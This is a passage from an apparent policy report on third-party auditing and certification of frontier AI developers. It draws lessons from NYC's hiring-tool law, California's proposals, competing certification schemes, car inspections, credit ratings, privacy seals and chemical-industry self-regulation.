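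| White House accord | Signatories, by voluntary commitment | Nobody | A committee of the company's board |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | A federal centre | The federal centre, which would publish combined findings |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools, yearly | Nobody | The public, in a summary |

### New York City's hiring law

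Of the audit requirements in the table, only New York City's has been in force long enough for researchers to study its results. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

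Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects different groups. If it selects 40 out of 100 men and 24 out of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6, well below the four-fifths rule of thumb in American discrimination law. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

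For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided the law didn't cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. An employer whose recruiters glance at each score before rejecting a candidate could argue the recruiters make the decision. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in violation.

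Auditors described similar problems in *Auditing Work* (2024), for which Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits. The law did not define clearly enough which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers decided among themselves. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed, which employers and vendors often controlled. Interviews with 16 people can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain why so few reports appeared.

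*Enforcement of Local Law 144 – Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2025), a report by the New York State Comptroller, examined how New York City enforced the law. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. It checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line never reached the right department.

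Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this kind of harm, because a rejected candidate seldom knows whether software produced the rejection and is even less likely to know whether the employer skipped an audit. People harmed by a frontier model might also struggle to connect their injury to a test that the developer never ran.

Local Law 144 would probably have worked better with approved auditors, but employers could still have decided that the law did not cover them, and the city would still have missed violations. Illinois has the advantage of watching only a handful of large frontier developers, and its revenue threshold is much harder to dispute than the definition of a hiring tool. But its officials will still have to read the audit reports and act on them.

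### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom's executive order had also asked for advice on whether to strengthen the law by requiring developers to accept IVOs on their premises, have their safety reports independently verified and maintain a "kill switch" for their models. The Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, responded with an 85-page plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The plan aims, among other things, to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately instead of just giving the appearance of oversight.

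Under California's plan, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. In an emergency, the state could order a developer to shut down a model immediately, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

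This would fill several gaps in SB 813. If an IVO found a serious danger, its report would reach officials with the power to intervene, as honest pollution audits did in Gujarat, so the IVO would no longer have to rely on the developer to act.

The state could also revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. Another recommendation in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* is to consider having state officials assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, and state assignment would relieve that pressure more directly than a ban on fees tied to results. But officials would need to know which auditor suits which danger, and few governments have staff with that knowledge.

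Another, less well-designed proposal would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. Access to computing power could help smaller evaluators and university researchers. But the surcharge would widen the price gap between thorough and superficial audits. A levy on developers' revenue would raise money without penalising those that buy more auditing.

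The plan has no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until a bill passes, a frontier developer in California can decline an audit, and SB 813 does not require an IVO that finds the developer's model dangerous to tell the state.

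## What happens when several schemes compete

A developer that can decline an audit can usually also choose which audit to have. Nobody needs permission to write a standard, so a rival scheme can appear whenever people dislike the existing ones or see a market those schemes don't serve. Forest owners who considered one timber scheme too strict and expensive set up another. In AI, ISO/IEC 42001 does not require auditors to test anything, which left room for AIUC-1. A scheme's owner earns fees or influence from it, and so has little reason to close it in favour of a competitor.

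Competition between certification schemes can make their requirements stricter or more lenient. Competition normally gives customers more of what they want at a lower price, and a certifier's customer is the company seeking the certificate, which may want an easy pass. Outsiders who rely on the certificate want a strict assessment. The effect on requirements depends on whether these outsiders can tell a strict certificate from a lenient one and care enough to insist on the strict one.

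### Why a strong product can afford a lenient certifier

In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the economists Lerner and Tirole analyze how an applicant chooses between certifiers. The applicant picks a certifier and decides what concessions to offer users, such as a lower price. The certifier then learns how good the product is and decides whether to endorse it. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users.

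Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give the model in simple notation. A user's benefit from the product is

U = a + b + c

where *a* is the quality everyone can see, *b* is the quality that only the certifier can discover, and *c* is the value of the applicant's concessions. The certifier cares about users but also about the applicant's profit, π. It endorses the product if U + απ is at least zero. The number α measures how friendly the certifier is to applicants. At α = 0 it considers only users, and as α rises it passes worse products. Users adopt an endorsed product if they expect U to be at least zero.

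Suppose *b* is equally likely to be any value from −10 to 10, π is 8 and nobody offers concessions. One applicant has a good public record, with *a* = −2, and the other a poor one, with *a* = −6. Without an endorsement, users would reject both. Each applicant looks for the friendliest certifier whose endorsement will still persuade users.

| | Good record (*a* = −2) | Poor record (*a* = −6) |
|---|---|---|
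| Average hidden quality that users need to expect | 2 | 6 |
| Lowest hidden quality the certifier can accept | −6 | 2 |
| Friendliest certifier that works | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
| Chance of an endorsement | 80% | 40% |

Users already think fairly well of the applicant with the good record and need only mild reassurance, so it can go to a certifier that passes four products in five. The other applicant has to accept a certifier that fails most products, and would also have to offer larger concessions if the example allowed them. Similarly, a well-known AI developer might need only a lenient evaluator and a short summary, while an unknown one would need a strict auditor and might have to publish the whole report.

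Choosing a lenient certifier therefore doesn't prove that a product is bad. But users in this example only break even on average. If the first applicant's hidden quality is −6, its product passes and leaves each user 8 points worse off.

Chiao and colleagues tested some of the model's predictions on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards. Bodies that favoured the owners of a technology demanded fewer concessions from them, for example on licensing patents, and mature technologies tended to go to bodies that favoured owners more. The first pattern was clearer in fields with many bodies. These are correlations about technical standards and patents, not safety, but they suggest that applicants choose roughly as the model predicts.

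The model assumes that users know how friendly each certifier is to the applicant, and that only the interests of the users and the applicant count. These assumptions may not hold for AI safety. An earlier version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, concluded that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive. That conclusion would not carry over to an AI model that helps criminals attack a hospital, because U and π do not include the patients' losses.

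### Five auditors and one pass

Lerner and Tirole's applicant goes to one certifier. A less scrupulous applicant could go to several and mention only the one that passed it.

Suppose an unsafe product has a 0.2 chance of passing any one audit, and the results of different audits are independent. The chance of failing all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33. The chance of at least one pass is

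1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Even if every auditor is honest and independently catches four in five unsafe products, a developer that can take an unsafe product to five auditors and disclose only a pass will get one about 67% of the time.

The certificate also becomes less informative. Suppose 50 safe products each pass an audit with probability 0.9, and 50 unsafe ones each pass with probability 0.2. If each product gets one attempt, 45 safe and 10 unsafe products pass on average, so 18% of the certified products are unsafe. With up to five attempts, nearly all the safe products and about 34 of the unsafe ones pass, and the unsafe share rises to 40%.

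Real audits are not independent. If all five auditors used the same test and it missed the same flaw every time, further attempts would leave the figure at 20%. Shopping around helps developers most when auditors measure the same quality in different ways, as ESG raters do and AI evaluators probably will. A developer might also fix the flaw after its first failure, in which case customers would want a second audit.

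A public register of every application and its result would largely prevent applicants from hiding their failures from customers. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) argues that certifiers have their own reasons to keep failures secret. Applicants fear the stigma of rejection and prefer a certifier that spares them. Secrecy also helps a certifier gain market power by making a lower-tier certificate look worse, presumably because outsiders suspect that its holder failed to get a better one. If only one scheme published failed applications, it might therefore lose applicants to its rivals, so all the schemes would have to start at once or a government would have to require it.

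### Garages that compete for drivers

Car inspections are useful for studying the effect of competition because there are millions of them and drivers can usually choose where to go. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price, so facilities could not compete by charging less. Many also sold repairs and wanted drivers to come back. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year.

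The researchers counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each extra competitor raised a car's chance of passing by only about 0.09 percentage points, after they allowed for the car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the neighbourhood. About 93% of cars passed anyway, so an extra competitor let through roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

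Several comparisons suggest that the cause was leniency and not some other difference between crowded and quiet areas:

- Competition had no such effect at facilities that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose.
- It raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose computers mechanics could more easily manipulate, but hardly at all for newer ones.
- New facilities responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones.
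- Luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages, showed no clear effect.

In a working paper, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each local market. They used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare the same companies and cars before and after a competitor arrived. The competitor's entry raised the overall pass rate at existing companies by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose by about 5 points from 90%, so only about half as many cars failed as before. Air pollution near monitoring stations rose by about 20%, but traffic accidents did not measurably increase.

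The effect was strongest where the newcomer ended a monopoly, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the New York result. If most garages in a crowded market are already lenient, one more can't make them much worse. When Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they also found almost no effect.

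They recommend giving each area a single inspection company and having companies compete for that contract instead of for drivers. Alternatively, the government could assign drivers to stations and charge those who want to switch. Either arrangement resembles a public body assigning evaluators to AI developers.

A single AI certifier would be riskier than a single car inspector, though, because engineers broadly agree on how to measure exhaust fumes, but nobody has settled how to test a frontier model. A sole certifier with a bad test would pass the same dangerous model every time, with no rival to expose the mistake. Assigning developers a lead auditor would stop them from shopping for a lenient one, and a second body could still catch the auditor's mistakes by repeating some of its tests with a different method.

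Drivers also have unusually bad incentives, because they want their cars to pass and mostly don't suffer from the fumes. A bank that buys an AI agent would suffer if the agent leaked its files, so it has a reason to find out which certificates are strict. The comparison with cars is closer for catastrophic risk, where the harm would fall mostly on other people.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Competition also seems to have made bond ratings worse, even though bond investors lose money when a rating is wrong. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

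In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch's market share grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to bonds' market prices and predicted default less well. In one of their calculations, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as sound when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

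Becker and Milbourn doubt that shopping explains this. Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch rated, so issuers were not replacing a strict agency with a lenient one. Becker and Milbourn think the loss of future profits is a more plausible cause. An agency with one serious rival can expect decades of high profits if investors trust it, so it has a strong reason not to risk them to please a client. A third agency reduces those profits and weakens that reason. If they are right, competition weakens the concern for reputation that is supposed to keep paid auditors honest.

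Ratings shopping may have mattered more for the mortgage securities central to the 2008 crisis. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) studied securities that banks had built from other mortgage-related debts and sold in slices. Slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades tended to be more severe. They call the evidence suggestive. More than 80% of the slices had two or three ratings, and the agencies' statistical models were also badly wrong about how many borrowers could default at once.

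Fear of losing clients can lead rating agencies to lower their standards even if no client leaves. A Senate inquiry uncovered a 2004 email in which an S&P manager planned to discuss changing the criteria for some securities "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals" (HuffPost, 2011). S&P said it had since strengthened the independence of its ratings. The inquiry's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, called the agencies' competition for business a race to the bottom, but also blamed poor data, too few staff and federal rules that made some investors buy highly rated securities. Investors who must hold securities with a certain grade have less reason to ask whether the grade is accurate.

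Investors partly recognised inflated credit ratings. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that companies tended to use agencies that were generous to them and often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Buyers demanded higher interest on bonds with inflated ratings, as Lerner and Tirole's model would predict. But bond buyers are professionals with decades of default records, while buyers of AI systems have no comparable record they could use to identify generous auditors.

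### Timber and coffee

Forest certification is the best-known case where competition between schemes may have raised requirements. Environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Many European forest owners, often families with small holdings, thought its rules suited large estates and gave owners too little say. In 1999 they set up a rival, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes that meet its common requirements. The American timber industry had started its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, a few years earlier, and it later joined PEFC.

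Christine Overdevest, a sociologist, found in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010) that the industry schemes tightened their requirements over time, though critics had expected them to drag standards down. The American programme, for example, at first relied on companies' own reports but later added independent audits and a separate board. Overdevest gives much of the credit to campaigners and buyers who kept publicly comparing the industry schemes with FSC. The industry schemes could not win over buyers who cared about forests as long as these comparisons kept showing the same gaps.

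This evidence is more about the written rules than the forests themselves. A scheme can add requirements on subjects that cost its members little and leave the expensive ones alone. The evidence also can't show what would have happened if FSC had faced no rival. FSC might have become stricter, or many forest owners might have stayed out of certification altogether. PEFC now covers considerably more forest than FSC.

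Coffee has even more schemes. Fairtrade concentrates on farmers' incomes, organic labels on chemicals, and the Rainforest Alliance on wildlife and habitats. UTZ emphasised farm management and traceability, and large coffee companies helped create a basic code called 4C. *The Emergence of a Standards Market* (2012), by Juliane Reinecke, Stephan Manning and Oliver von Hagen, found that the schemes grew more alike, partly by agreeing on how a credible scheme should write standards and check farms. Each also kept some distinguishing feature to attract buyers, and the combination allowed many schemes to survive side by side. UTZ and the Rainforest Alliance merged in 2018, but the others remain, and a farmer who sells to several buyers may still have to pay for several audits.

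Buyers could tell timber schemes apart by name, which helps explain why competition had the opposite effect on those schemes from its effect on car inspections. Every garage in New York issued the same pass, so a garage gained nothing by being strict. FSC and PEFC had different logos, and campaigners had the time and knowledge to explain how the schemes differed.

AI certification has both kinds of competition. The bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 all issue certificates for the same standard, much as the garages did, and accreditation is the main defence against lenient auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 have different names, as FSC and PEFC do, so critics could compare them and push them to improve. This would be much easier if the schemes published test results instead of only passes.

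### Eighteen efforts on AI security

Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, mapped 18 initiatives by companies, governments and non-profits, including at least six launched between April and August 2026. The survey is a company blog post and covers security more than broader safety. Zenity also sponsors one of the initiatives, the Coalition for Secure AI, and has a seat on its governing board. Its count is still a useful guide to where people are working.

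| Subject | Initiatives working on it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Security of AI agents | 7 |
| Security standards for models and systems | 7 |
| Catastrophic risk, including chemical and biological weapons | 2 or 3 |
| Certification and compliance | 2 or 3 |
| Content moderation | 1 |

Six of the seven initiatives on agents involve Western companies or agencies, among them NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI. Several are separately working out how an agent should prove its identity and what it should be allowed to do. Zenity found no shared working group that connects them and expects incompatible standards unless they coordinate. The seventh is a Chinese standards committee. Its drafters come from Chinese companies and institutes, and it has no real channel to the others. Two organisations each use the name AI-ISAC for a centre that shares information about threats.

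The same companies sit on many of these bodies. Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18, and Anthropic in eight. This overlap could help the initiatives converge, because a company that belongs to several has a reason to avoid conflicting rules. It also gives the companies whose models need checking a say in many of the initiatives. But the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched in July, has over 100 participants and excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

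In *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers*, Willing (2026) says the growing number of alliances could make it hard for buyers to choose between them. Zenity wants the industry to run a shared register of who is doing what, instead of a merger. That is a sensible first step because it costs little and doesn't require anyone to give up a standard, though it would not settle which standard is strict enough.

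Most of the 18 initiatives don't issue certificates, so developers can't yet do much shopping around, even where the initiatives overlap. A developer that wanted an easy certificate for catastrophic risk would find almost nothing to choose from, and for these risks having too few schemes is currently a bigger problem than having too many. But if the Chilean result carries over to AI, a second certifier may do more damage than a sixth, so a government that wants a common minimum should set it before the second one arrives.

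### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator but could choose which one, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the regulators' results and could take away the licence of any that fell short.

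A government might, for instance, limit the number of serious crashes that AI systems for driving trucks may cause per million miles. One regulator might test the software in simulators while another puts monitors on the road. Regulators could then compete on price and method, but a lenient one would lose its licence if the trucks it oversaw crashed too often.

This proposal answers the main objection to rival schemes, as long as the government can measure the result. The government can count crashes, but it can't wait for engineered pandemics to happen before judging whether a scheme prevents them. For catastrophic risk it would have to use indirect measures, such as how often an independent team gets past a developer's safeguards. Those measures bring back the disagreements about testing that the proposal was meant to leave to the market.

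California's SB 813 adopts only part of the idea, because it keeps audits voluntary and sets no required result. If state-designated auditors began to compete by being lenient, officials would have no agreed measure for detecting the leniency.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han examine how a government should pay licensed regulators. They use evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whatever strategy earns the most. An obvious approach is a *bounty*, which rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. They warn that bounties can fail because companies learn how careful their regulator is and adjust their behaviour.

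Suppose a thorough audit costs $30,000 more than a superficial one and the reward is $100,000 (both figures are invented). Developers behave safely under a thorough regulator and unsafely under a lax one.

| Payment rule | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty: $100,000 for catching an unsafe developer | Catches nobody, because its developer behaves safely, and loses $30,000 | Misses the violation and earns nothing |
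| Vigilant incentive: $100,000 unless the government finds a violation that the regulator missed | Keeps $70,000 | Keeps $100,000 if nobody discovers the violation, and nothing if somebody does |

Under the bounty, the thorough regulator does worse because it has succeeded, so regulators drift towards superficial audits. Bova and colleagues recommend *vigilant incentives*, under which the government pays every regulator except those that missed something they should have caught. If the government discovers a missed violation with probability *q*, the lax regulator in the example expects $100,000 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the thorough regulator's $70,000 once *q* exceeds 0.3.

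The result comes from a model, and real regulators also care about their reputation and about being rehired. But it implies that the government must recheck regulators' work itself. If it never does, *q* is close to zero and the lax regulator wins under either rule. Gujarat's regulator relied on engineering colleges to repeat its auditors' measurements. A government that licensed AI regulators would need its own technical institute, with access to the same models, to repeat some of their tests.

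### Recognition, legal floors and large buyers

Rival schemes can coexist without much confusion if they recognise one another's certificates. PEFC did this for national forest schemes, so that a sawmill could treat certified timber from Finland and Austria the same way. But applicants may then choose the least demanding scheme, because its certificate is worth as much as the others. PEFC therefore checks national schemes against common requirements before endorsing them.

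Mutual recognition in AI certification exists only within ISO/IEC 42001. Under the worldwide accreditation arrangement, a certificate from an accredited body in Japan should count in Germany. Full recognition between ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 would make little sense, because a test of one agent cannot replace an audit of how a company manages all its AI. The two schemes could still accept each other's evidence where they overlap, such as on incident handling, so applicants wouldn't pay twice for the same check.

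A legal minimum standard deals with leniency more directly. If every certifier has to apply it, a developer can shop around to save money or time but not to avoid the standard. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws on frontier AI set part of such a standard. But they mostly require developers to assess risks and follow their own procedures, so certifiers could still compete over how much risk to accept. Car inspectors in New York were lenient even though state law fixed the test, so someone also has to check that certifiers apply the standard.

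A large buyer can also make schemes' standards more alike by refusing certificates it considers weak. In 1999 Home Depot, the American hardware chain, promised to favour certified wood, which then mostly meant wood certified by FSC. When the British government assessed timber schemes for its own purchases in 2004, it accepted PEFC certificates as proof that wood was legal but not that it was sustainable. PEFC revised its rules, and the government later accepted its certificates as proof of both.

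No buyer has that much influence over frontier AI. Developers sell to millions of people and companies, and most customers could not judge a safety certificate. Governments are the buyers most likely to gain that influence, since they buy AI for defence, health and welfare offices, and some already employ people who test models. A group of governments that agreed to buy only from developers whose audits met a common standard could influence the schemes without passing a law. But a government that wants the most capable model for its armed forces may be reluctant to reject it for lacking a certificate.

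## What a certificate tells outsiders

A hospital comparing a certified AI developer with an uncertified one wants to know whether the certified one is more likely to be safe. That depends on what the standard requires, but also on which companies apply, which pass and what they do afterwards.

### When an unsafe company applies

Suppose each attempt at certification costs a company $50,000 in fees and staff time, and a certificate brings in $1 million of extra profit. (These figures are illustrative, as are the others in this example.) An unsafe company gains from applying if

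chance of passing × benefit > cost of trying

If applying for a certificate costs $50,000 and passing is worth $1 million, an unsafe company will apply unless its chance of passing is below 5%. An audit that catches nine in ten unsafe companies would not deter them, because each would still have a 10% chance of passing.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a degree can signal ability. Employers can't observe how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree is hard enough that only they bother, employers can infer ability from it even if the courses taught nothing useful. A certificate can work the same way, because an unsafe company spends more on average to pass. If each attempt costs $50,000 and companies retry until they pass, a company with a 90% chance of passing each time spends about $56,000 on average, while one with a 5% chance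 spends $1 million. If the audit is so lenient that both pass easily, they spend nearly the same amount, and outsiders can't use the certificate to tell them apart.

Suppose unsafe companies have a 20% chance of passing, so that each expects to gain $150,000 by applying. The scheme owner could raise the cost of an attempt above $200,000, but safe companies would have to pay it too, and small ones might give up. Penalties for failing or for holding an undeserved certificate would fall more heavily on unsafe companies. If the scheme published every failure, and each failure cost the company $200,000 in lost sales, an unsafe company would expect to lose $10,000 by applying. It would also be deterred if the scheme withdrew four out of five undeserved certificates before they brought in any money.

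Outsiders can still learn from a certificate when some unsafe companies apply, as long as most of them fail. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to show that a certificate should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy companies get it more often than untrustworthy ones do.

Even when an audit is fairly accurate, certified companies can be more likely to be unsafe than uncertified ones. Suppose there are 100 safe companies and 100 unsafe ones, and an audit passes 90% of safe applicants and 20% of unsafe ones. If everyone applies, 90 safe and 20 unsafe companies get the certificate. But if 80 of the safe companies don't apply, perhaps because customers already trust them, only 18 safe companies get it, along with the same 20 unsafe ones. About 53% of certified companies are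 then unsafe, compared with 49% of the rest, so a customer would do slightly better to choose a company without the certificate.

### Selection, treatment and symbolic adoption

Certified companies may be safer because safer companies chose to apply (*selection*) or because the scheme's requirements made them safer (a *treatment* effect). In symbolic adoption, companies get the certificate without changing how they work.

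Suppose researchers could count serious incidents per year before and after some developers obtained a certificate.

| | Certified developers, before | Certified developers, after | Other developers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Treatment | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Symbolic adoption | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Someone who sees only the later figures can't tell selection from treatment, since certified developers have four incidents each and the others eight in both cases. This may not matter to a customer, because the certificate points to a safer supplier either way. It should matter a great deal to a government considering compulsory certification, because if the whole difference comes from selection, forcing the other developers to get certificates would leave them with eight incidents each.

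Real schemes usually mix the three, so researchers try to compare companies with their own earlier records or to correct statistically for the reasons companies joined.

### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold privacy seals that websites could display on their registration and payment pages. Microsoft and eBay both displayed one. Edelman used TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list to compare certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites.

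Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites, to find out which sites deserved trust. The software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week.

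SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's own rules, which covered privacy and didn't limit how many emails a site could send. A site could therefore fail the tests and still be entitled to its seal. This is a defence of TRUSTe's auditing, but it isn't much help to a customer who took the seal as a general sign of honesty.

TRUSTe had little to deter bad applicants. It relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and on user complaints. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. According to one report, it revoked two certificates in ten years. In its terms, it also told users not to rely on its certifications.

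In its reply, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website to be certified. Some sites may have improved, and Edelman's comparison can't rule this out because it has no data on how the sites behaved before certification. But a scheme that passes 88% of applicants gives an untrustworthy site good reason to apply, and a required change could be as small as rewording a privacy policy.

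A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, evaluated its applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. Only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites, so the difference could be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, certified sites were estimated to be more likely to be untrustworthy than uncertified ones, though that could also be chance. BBBOnLine's evaluations were slow, few sites joined, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

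In theory, customers eventually stop trusting a seal that untrustworthy companies hold, and companies then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that this can take years because people who learn slowly keep judging the seal by its early members. TRUSTe began with a small group of respectable companies. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. These figures assume that the sites' behaviour hadn't changed by the time they were tested. AI schemes are also starting with well-known companies, so customers should be careful about extending the same trust to companies that join later.

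### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme its members had to join. It set out more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

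King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity, then compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme, which may have attracted them because they had more to fear from lawsuits and regulators.

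Members also reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record over time. Few companies joined or left during the period, so that comparison rested on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The results show no visible improvement from membership, but they don't establish that it made companies worse.

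The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used records from 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

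The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by pushing companies to join. That is debatable, since such pressure may also make managers more careful in general. Even the smaller estimate would mean savings of $180 million a year. But membership also appears to have raised plants' toxic pollution by about 16% over the same period.

The contrast may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary programme may help managers do what already serves the company. Similarly, an AI developer has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, but weaker reasons to prevent harm to strangers.

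### What happened after outside auditors arrived

From 2005, the trade association required every member to obtain certification from an accredited audit firm. Auditors visited each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and the certificate ran for three years. Responsible Care is unusually useful to study because researchers can compare the programme before and after it required outside audits.

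*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants and found no statistically discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

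The audits may have had an effect too small to detect in these results. By 2002 the law already covered about three-quarters of Responsible Care's original requirements for companies, which left the auditors less to improve, and the auditors checked management systems rather than emissions.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, presents the programme as a success. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and a 39% fall in sulphur oxide emissions relative to output. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much certification contributed to these falls. Over the period King and Lenox studied, toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half.

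The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have protected members' reputations more than it changed their behaviour. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one company did less harm to the others after the programme began. Outsiders may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the other companies were now safer.

### ISO 14001 and the plants behind the certificate

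The best evidence that certification can change behaviour comes from ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities that had to follow air pollution law. By the end of 2001, 151 of them were certified. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility.

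Potoski and Prakash measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility was breaking the rules. They estimated how likely each facility was to seek certification from its earlier violations, inspections, size and location, and corrected for this when comparing facilities. Certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months out of 24. This is a large effect, since facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average, but the margin of error puts the reduction anywhere from about one point to 14.

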